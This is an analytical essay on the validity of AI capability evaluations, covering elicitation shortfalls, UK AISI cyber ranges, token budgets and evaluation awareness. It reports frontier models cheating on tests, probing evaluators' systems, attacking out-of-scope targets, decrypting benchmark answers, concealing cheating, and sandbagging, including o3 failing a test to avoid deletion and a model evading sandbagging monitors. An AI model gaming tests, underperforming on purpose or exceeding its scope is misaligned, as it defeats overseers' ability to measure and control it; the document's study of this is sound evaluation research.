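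The formula also assumes that the 5% applies to every task. A model that scores 5% on a set of tasks might have a 5% chance at each, or it might always solve one in twenty and never solve the rest. Ten attempts would raise the score to 40% in the first case and leave it at 5% in the second. Real sets of tasks tend to be mixtures, so repeated attempts usually help less than the formula predicts from the average score. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results on professional hacking exercises and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. With a 5% chance at every exercise, 28 attempts would have been enough. They thought 367 attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker who can search for weaknesses offline, but would probably deter one who has to avoid notice on a live system.

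### When two models get unequal effort

A claim that a model cannot do something rests on a single score, with no second score to subtract, so Campbell and Stanley's list has no category for an elicitation shortfall. Repeating the test does not reveal the shortfall, because a thousand repetitions with a poor scaffold only give a very precise estimate of what the model does with that scaffold.

The error reappears on the list, as instrumentation, when evaluators compare two models after unequal effort. Let *T* be the best score each model could reach within the budget and *E* its shortfall, so that the evaluator observes *T* − *E*. The observed difference is then

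(*T*new − *E*new) − (*T*old − *E*old) = (*T*new − *T*old) − (*E*new − *E*old)

If evaluators underestimate two models by the same amount, the comparison between them is correct even though both scores are too low. Unequal shortfalls bias the comparison. Suppose two models could both reach 60%, but evaluators fall 25 points short with the old one and only 5 points short with the new one because their methods have improved. The new model will appear 20 points more capable.

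OpenAI's study contains a comparison of this kind. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but tested rival open models without retraining them, which they say underestimates what the rivals could do in the worst case. They wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to the danger from models already available. Retraining only gpt-oss makes it look more dangerous by comparison, so their conclusion that it added little is stronger than if they had treated every model alike. A developer who retrained only the rivals would make its own model look less dangerous by comparison.

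The traditional remedy for instrumentation is to use the same instrument for both measurements, but this only partly works on models. A prompt or scaffold tuned for the old model may not suit the new one, so the same procedure can underestimate the two models' abilities by different amounts. Putting equal effort into finding the best procedure for each model reduces this threat but does not rule it out, because some models' abilities are easier to elicit than others'.

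### Old models and weak methods in published research

Unequal and undocumented effort is common in published research on language models. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. These papers did not test dangerous capabilities, but many support claims about what AI can and cannot do.

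They measured how far behind the tested models were using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on the index, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

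The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may choose newer models, so this figure may not hold for the rest. Both figures show that papers lag behind, but the evidence for a lag of ten points is weaker than the evidence that there is a lag.

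The papers reported even less about elicitation. Of the full-text papers that tested a model able to reason at length before answering, 21.2% reported whether this feature was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A reader who sees that AI fails at diagnosis may be unable to find out that the study tested a small, cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

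The "publication elicitation gap" that Gringras and Salahshoor describe combines two different errors. The first is testing an old or cheap model and drawing a conclusion about AI in general. This is an error of external validity, like testing one school and generalizing to all schools, and better prompting would not correct it. The second is testing a model with weak prompts and no tools. This produces an elicitation shortfall, which would remain even if the conclusion named the exact model.

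The errors can accumulate. In the audit's illustration, a study falls slightly short in nine respects, such as the model's age, its tools and its reasoning setting. If each shortcoming independently leaves 95% of the performance, the study measures 0.95^9, or 63%, of what the best available system could do. At 90% each, it measures 39%. The audit warns that independence is a simplification, because a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. It also did not rerun any of the studies, so it cannot show how many of the reported failures a current model would repeat.

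## Simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 leading systems. AISI avoids several of the faults that Gringras and Salahshoor found in published research. It tests current models, sometimes before their release, and usually reports how many tokens they could use. Developers let it switch off the safeguards that make models refuse to carry out attacks. Its cyber tests therefore show which threats to validity remain when an evaluator has good access and a generous budget.

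### Short puzzles and whole networks

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. AISI has 96 of these tasks and often uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the 70 include 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience and only 8 that typically need ten years of security experience.

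A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself, recovering from its mistakes. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute built ranges because the short tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity, and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Zero Energy, the hardest, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the older ranges, it has no planted route for models to find.

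In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) and published its results, along with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

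In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The table gives the number of runs in which each model finished a network, with 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small counts.

| Model | Network | Runs finished | 95% interval |
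|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

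An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The two Astra models differ mainly in speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. The five hours in the title refers only to the fastest run.

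### Three runs in ten and six in ten

The later Mythos checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, but this is weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better at the task. The two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of their 20 combined runs. If those successes had fallen among the runs at random, the earlier checkpoint would have had three or fewer of them 18% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which counts gaps at least this large in either direction, gives p = 0.37.

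Ten runs of each checkpoint were unlikely to show a statistically significant difference. Since the earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs, the later one would have needed nine successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint. AISI puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500, not counting the work of checking the transcripts. That is cheap compared with eight weeks of laboratory work with 153 people.

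The later checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which gave AISI another reason to call it stronger. But if the earlier checkpoint had also made ten attempts, the change from no completions to three would give p = 0.21. The average number of steps completed is probably a better measure than the number of finished runs, because it distinguishes a run that stalled at step 5 from one that stalled at step 31. However, the 32 steps in a run are not independent results, because a model stuck on one step cannot attempt the steps that depend on it.

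Chance does not explain the December result, because the difference is extreme enough for small samples to suffice. GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in all twelve runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.002. If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run were counted as a failure, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate would still be 66%.

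Chance matters much more for claims of inability. At the same 5% level, twenty failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 13.9%, and ten with a rate as high as 26%. More failed runs would lower these limits, but they would not reduce an elicitation shortfall, which is the difference between the measured performance and what better methods could elicit.

The Last Ones shows how different these two errors are. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that no model had finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose an evaluator had allowed Mythos Preview only 2.5 million per run, the limit AISI uses for many of its flag tasks. Ten runs would presumably have produced ten failures and an upper bound of 26% on the success rate. A hundred such runs would have lowered the bound to 3%. The evaluator would then have been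 very sure of a figure about a tenth of the success rate the same model achieved with 100 million tokens.

AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable. This is a sensible way to reduce sampling error. But a long series of identical failures looks precise, so such a rule could stop early on exactly the tasks where the budget was too small.

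### Changes to the instrument

AISI has often changed how it measures models, a threat to validity that Campbell and Stanley called instrumentation. For the easier flag tasks, its April comparison averaged ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for models from GPT-5 onward, all with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For the harder tasks, it averaged five runs with a limit of 50 million. On The Last Ones, the newest models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Several older models had only five runs of that length, and GPT-4o never had more than 10 million tokens.

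The number of runs biases any claim about which model was first to finish a network, but it affects only the precision of an average. A model with a 10% chance of finishing a network has a 41% chance of finishing at least once in five runs, 65% in ten and 79% in fifteen. A model as good as the earlier Mythos checkpoint, with a true rate of 30%, would fail five runs in a row 17% of the time. An older model that had five long runs may therefore have been able to finish The Last Ones too, but this is unlikely, since Opus 4.6 had ten runs and completed six fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview.

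Changing the token limit distorts the results much more. AISI summarizes a model's performance on its flag tasks as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, or 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, so an evaluator who raised the limit this much halfway through a series would record about 13 months of progress without any change in the model.

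AISI avoids this by keeping the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its trend, but extra tokens help newer models more. Across the past year's models, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower limit, a trend 60% steeper would have a doubling time of 2.9 months. The fixed limit makes the scores comparable in that every model had the same allowance, but it leaves newer models further below their best achievable performance. Keeping the instrument constant therefore introduces its own bias by understating how fast the best achievable performance is rising.

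The choice of token limit does not invalidate every comparison. When AISI compared downloadable models with Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models, it gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months before it. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, the higher limit changed the scores, but each downloadable model still matched the same closed models.

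The flag tasks have also become too easy. AISI says that without the 2.5 million limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the limit. The longest task AISI reported would take an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the tasks the models were given, unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

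None of this casts much doubt on the direction of the trend. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software tasks. The exact speed is much less certain. The move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy also changed the instrument, but the success rate rose even though Zero Energy is harder, which is good evidence of progress since April. This increase cannot be converted into a rate of progress because AISI cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is.

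### The setup error

In the December test, a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models still had no login credentials, but that AISI describes the situation as assumed compromise, in which an attacker already has a foothold.

The error seems to have applied to all three models, so it does not by itself explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. But a head start may help only a model good enough to use it, in which case the error widened the gap. The error also makes Sol's failure more informative, because Sol failed from an easier starting point than AISI had planned.

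The error seriously weakens the claim that a model can break into such a network from outside, because the runs began partway in and nobody knows how many would have succeeded from the intended starting point. It weakens the comparison with April less, because attacks on The Last Ones also begin after the attacker has gained initial access, so the mistake made the two ranges more alike in this respect.

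AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Running the same model from both should directly measure the effect of the extra access.

Internet access also varied between tests. AISI deliberately left it on for an exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on two ranges, reasoning that a human attacker would have it. It was off throughout the December test. A model without internet access cannot look up documentation or download tools, so the lack of access probably made Zero Energy harder, which is the opposite of the setup error's effect.

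### Tokens as a dose

Evaluators can vary the token budget, like the dose in a drug trial, and measure the same model's success rate at each level. AISI did this with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, and reported the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points.

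AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern held, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The pattern must break down eventually because success rates can't exceed 100%, but it explains why low token limits can hide much of a model's capability and why removing those limits becomes expensive.

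About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so the gains did not come only from finishing the same tasks more reliably. AISI estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour, and billions if it takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for judging whether a model could run an attack by itself.

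On The Last Ones, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected further gains beyond it. The score of 3 in 10 is therefore a lower bound on what that checkpoint could do. In December every completed run succeeded, so a larger token budget could have made a difference only for Sol. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

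Scores on other tests do plateau. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when it gets no feedback. It also notes METR's evidence that the gains may not continue for all software tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks because they were likewise concerned that a low score at a single restrictive budget may reflect the evaluation's setup more than the model.

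METR proposes that a single score at some reasonable level of spending is enough if spending more hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if the score rises steeply with it. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would find by checking whether more computing still lets models complete new tasks.

Whether a token budget is large enough depends on the attacker. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a serious attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million. Irregular recommends reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, the cost per success is about $283. As the budget rises from a very low level, the cost per success falls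 at first, because short runs almost never succeed. It then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what an attacker would choose to spend, but the model may be able to do more with a larger one.

### A network without defenders

AISI's earlier ranges had no security staff and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Zero Energy, a later range, is closer to a real target. It has automated security controls, but still has nobody watching for attacks and responding to them. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber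 Security Centre reviewed the design.

Even a small chance of being stopped at each step could prevent most attacks. Suppose that an attack takes 32 steps and that a security team has an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each one. A model that would always finish on an undefended network would then finish 0.95^32, or 19%, of its attacks. With a 10% chance per step, it would finish 3%. In practice, detection at one step is not independent of detection at the next, and many teams notice an intrusion long before they manage to stop it. The figures also assume that the model behaves as it did in the test, where it faced no penalty for noise and so had no reason to be quiet. A model instructed to avoid detection might take fewer risks.

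Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a related ability, evasion. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly equal on it, at 52% and 51%, although Astra led by 100% to 94% on short tasks that simulate network attacks and by 100% to 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The difference between these models on Zero Energy was total, but Zero Energy does not test whether anyone would have detected them, so it does not show that the ability to avoid detection has improved as much as the ability to find a way in.

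OpenAI places a model in its highest cyber risk category, Critical, if the model can devise and execute novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" can describe a network with good controls and no staff, or one with everything a careful organization would have. The definition needs to specify which, because construct validity requires the word to have the same meaning in the test and the threshold. The setup error also makes the phrase "from start to finish" harder to apply.

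Other differences between Zero Energy and a real company are harder to weigh. The range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. Twelve successful runs are a reasonable sample of what GPT-6.2 Astra does, but only on this network. Repeating the test on Zero Energy would not show how the model would do against another company, so each interval in the table describes success only on the range tested. AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its flag tasks because it has so few ranges.

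Campbell and Stanley would call these threats to external validity, and their remedy, testing in settings more like the one of interest, also applies here. Evaluators can do this more easily than most social scientists, since they can build another network and hire people to defend it. They can also vary one feature at a time. Running the same model on Zero Energy with and without a security team, in random order, would show how much the defenders reduce its success. Until someone does that, the December result supports a claim only about networks without active defenders, which probably include many real networks.

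The absence of defenders strengthens a claim that a model is incapable and weakens a claim that it is dangerous. A model that fails on an undefended network would probably also fail on the same network with defenders, provided the evaluators used enough tokens and a good scaffold. AISI still warns against concluding too much from a failure. The earlier Mythos checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial controls, so its failure does not show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

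### Routes that nobody intended

A model can also find the flag in a way the designers did not intend. If a task comes from a public competition, someone may have posted a solution online, and a model with internet access can look it up during the run. Unlike contamination, in which the answer was already in the training data, this can happen even with a task published after training ended. A model may also attack the software that runs the test instead of the intended target.

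In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it in some runs. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates include attempts whether or not they succeeded, and the automated monitor that counted them may have missed some.

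The effect on a score depends on how the evaluator treats the affected runs. Suppose a model makes 100 runs, of which 50 succeed by the intended route, 10 succeed only by an unintended one, and 40 fail. Counting the 10 as successes gives 60%, counting them as failures gives 50%, and discarding them gives 50 out of 90, or 56%. For the models AISI checked, the share of runs in which the model attempted an unintended route limits how much the score could have been inflated. Even if every attempt had worked in a run that would otherwise have failed, GPT-5.4's score would have risen by at most 14 points, apart from cases the monitor missed.

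Discarding the runs in which a model took a shortcut can bias the results, just as discarding people who drop out of an experiment can. A model may be more likely to look for a shortcut when it is stuck, in which case the discarded runs are mostly ones it would have failed, and the remaining runs overstate its ability. Counting the shortcut runs as failures can understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. An evaluator can avoid this choice by closing the shortcut and running the task again from the beginning.

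Whether an unintended success should count also depends on the claim. Looking up a published solution shows little about a model's ability to attack a company, since company networks don't have published solutions. Breaking into the test software is against the rules, but it may require the same skills as the attack the test was meant to measure. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. It failed, and a pass rate would have recorded only the failure. The attempt matters more than the failure to someone worried about what the model might do outside a test.

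AISI reads the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published figures. It cannot rely on the models to report cheating, because they did not consistently acknowledge attempts when asked and often did not mention them in their written reasoning. AISI also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in the worst case it can invalidate an evaluation.

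Transcripts can also reveal errors that make a model look too weak. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty use of tools, both of which a pass rate records as ordinary failures. A run that ended because a tool broke is evidence about the tool, not about the model's ability. Evaluators who read only the successful transcripts, looking for shortcuts, will correct only the errors that make a model look too capable.

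Zero Energy avoids part of this difficulty. The models had no internet access, so they could not search for a solution. The designers had not planted a route, so any way through the company's network was legitimate. The exception is the access that AISI gave the models by mistake. A model that uses it breaks no rule, so the run can fairly count as a success, but that success is evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold.

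## Tests that the model recognises as tests

Reactive arrangements, one of Campbell and Stanley's threats to external validity, let people know they are in an experiment. To avoid them in schools, Campbell and Stanley advised having regular teachers deliver the treatment at a plausible point in the term and measuring the results with ordinary examinations, so that pupils would notice nothing unusual.

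Language models can also pick up signs that they are being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, and the term does not imply consciousness. Recognition could change what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives a user, or how well it scores on a test of skill. Joe O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, calls tests of what a model chooses to do propensity evaluations and distinguishes them from dangerous-capability evaluations. Most of the evidence is about propensity.

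### How well models tell tests from ordinary use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use. The team asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored about 0.92. The top score was 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

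*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of three companies beat its predecessors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 this time, so scores from the two sets of transcripts are not comparable.

*EvalDetectBench* also found two faults in the earlier method. First, Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions because they worked well on GPT-4.1. Using the same five on every model did not fully elicit some models' ability to recognise tests, and understated their scores by up to 0.08. Second, every model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts, although it should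 have explained none.

Recognition is weaker in smaller models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on 500 of the 2025 study's chat transcripts. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

All these studies ask the model directly, so they probably overstate how often it would consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Developers usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this happened in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. At the same reasoning setting, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, it was 50.6%.

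These counts are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In AISI's comparison, the share of interactions in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 identified tests more often when asked afterwards. Accounts of that increase differ. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives a rise from 12.5% to 45.5%, while Joe O'Brien gives one from 72% to 80%. Someone who looked only at the written reasoning would have concluded that recognition was declining.

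### Effects on what a model chooses to do

Recognition biases a test only if it also affects behavior. Suppose a model takes a share *r* of tests to be tests and also mistakes a share *f* of ordinary uses for tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. A test will then show a rate of *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, and ordinary use will show *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*. The test understates misbehavior by the difference:

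(*r* − *f*)(*b* − *a*)

The difference between the misbehaviour rates in tests and in ordinary use is zero if the model cannot tell the two apart, or if suspecting a test does not change its behaviour. Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to suspecting a test in 81% of tests (*r*) and 19% of ordinary use (*f*), assuming that its ratings of test and real transcripts are normally distributed with equal spread and that it makes both kinds of error equally often. If such a model misbehaved 2% of the time when it suspected a test and 10% of the time otherwise, it would misbehave in 3.5% of tests and 8.5% of ordinary use.

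Researchers disagree about the size of *b* − *a*. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI in which removing remarks about being tested from models' written reasoning made covert misbehavior more common, and inserting such remarks made it less common. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and others that made similar edits to open models and found small effects at most. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. These results may all be correct, since they come from different models and measure different behavior.

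The direction of the effect also varies. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. When the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better when observed. Compliance also fell, to 12.2%, when the prompt added that the situation was real, although it should have risen if the models had been behaving well only because they suspected a test. Perhaps any remark about the stakes makes these models more cautious.

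A model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Some of that gap may come from the requests themselves, because a request that looks like a test of instruction-following may also be easier to comply with.

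Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when it was not told whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the internet was explicitly prohibited. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. AISI says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI also warns that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

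Some evaluators have responded by withholding judgment. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given how often the model mentioned being tested and how little time Apollo had. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), omits the full results of a set of blackmail and murder scenarios because the model so clearly recognised them as tests.

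### Effects on capability scores

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is the main reason to worry about models recognising dangerous-capability evaluations. Joe O'Brien describes a chemistry test that OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed after reading a note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. This shows that a leading model can sandbag without being instructed to, but not how often models sandbag on ordinary capability tests, which seldom come with such a note. In this case, the model needed a reason to avoid a high score as well as the ability to recognise the test.

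To sandbag, a model has to work out which ability the evaluators are measuring. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model tried to game the result but in about 70% of samples was completely wrong about what was being measured. Such a model may lower the wrong score. But OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. This shows an ability rather than a tendency, but a clean report from such a monitor is now weaker evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

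A model that sandbagged whenever it suspected a test would also sandbag when it mistook ordinary use for a test. If it made that mistake in 19% of ordinary uses, its developer and customers would probably notice. They would be much less likely to notice a model that sandbags only on tasks that look dangerous, because ordinary users seldom ask for those.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes searched for the benchmark's own answers and tried to decrypt them instead of working out the answers itself. Recognition helps here because only a test has an answer key. The result of *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests that a model may also refuse less when it thinks the evaluators are testing its skill, and so do better on a dangerous task than it would for a member of the public. This second effect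 matters less when the evaluators have already removed the refusals.

A model that recognises a test may stop trying because it wrongly decides the task is impossible, with no intent to conceal its abilities or cheat. On a set of very hard hacking problems, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning about the test was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

These isolated cases don't give an average effect on capability scores. This gap matters because capability tests are often the easiest to recognize. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognized a test. It printed the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, compared with 14.8% of ordinary conversations and 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test.

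An evaluator who claims that a model cannot do something wants to see the model's best performance, even if it would make less effort in ordinary use. Recognising the test does not harm that claim if the model then does its best, as teachers want pupils to do in an exam. Recognition threatens the claim when it reduces the model's effort, and much less when it leads the model to the answers.

### Tests or formatting

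A model may recognise a test without its output showing this, so researchers have looked for signs of recognition in its internal activity. They use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes also correctly classified current safety tests as tests, which the team took as a sign that these tests already looked artificial to models.

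In a 2026 workshop paper, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova pointed out that test prompts usually look like exam questions and real prompts usually look like conversation, so a probe could separate them by layout alone. Using a smaller Llama model, Devbunova varied layout separately from whether a prompt was a test. The exam questions came from standard benchmarks and the real requests from users' conversations with a chatbot. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests as exam questions, and took conversational test prompts from the opening lines in a benchmark about understanding dialogue. Devbunova trained one probe only on exam questions and ordinary requests, as is usual, and a second on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of each kind that each probe classified as tests.

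| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Real use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | Real use | Exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format of requests almost perfectly and did not track their purpose. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without exam structure had hardly any effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. Devbunova concludes that probes trained in the usual way cannot isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

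The second probe's results are some evidence that the model represents a prompt's purpose separately from its format, but weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. All the conversational test prompts came from a single dataset and were shorter than the others, so the probe could have learned to recognize that dataset. An opening line of dialogue also contains little to show that it came from a test, so a score of 100% is suspicious and the usual probe's 0% on these lines is hardly a failure.

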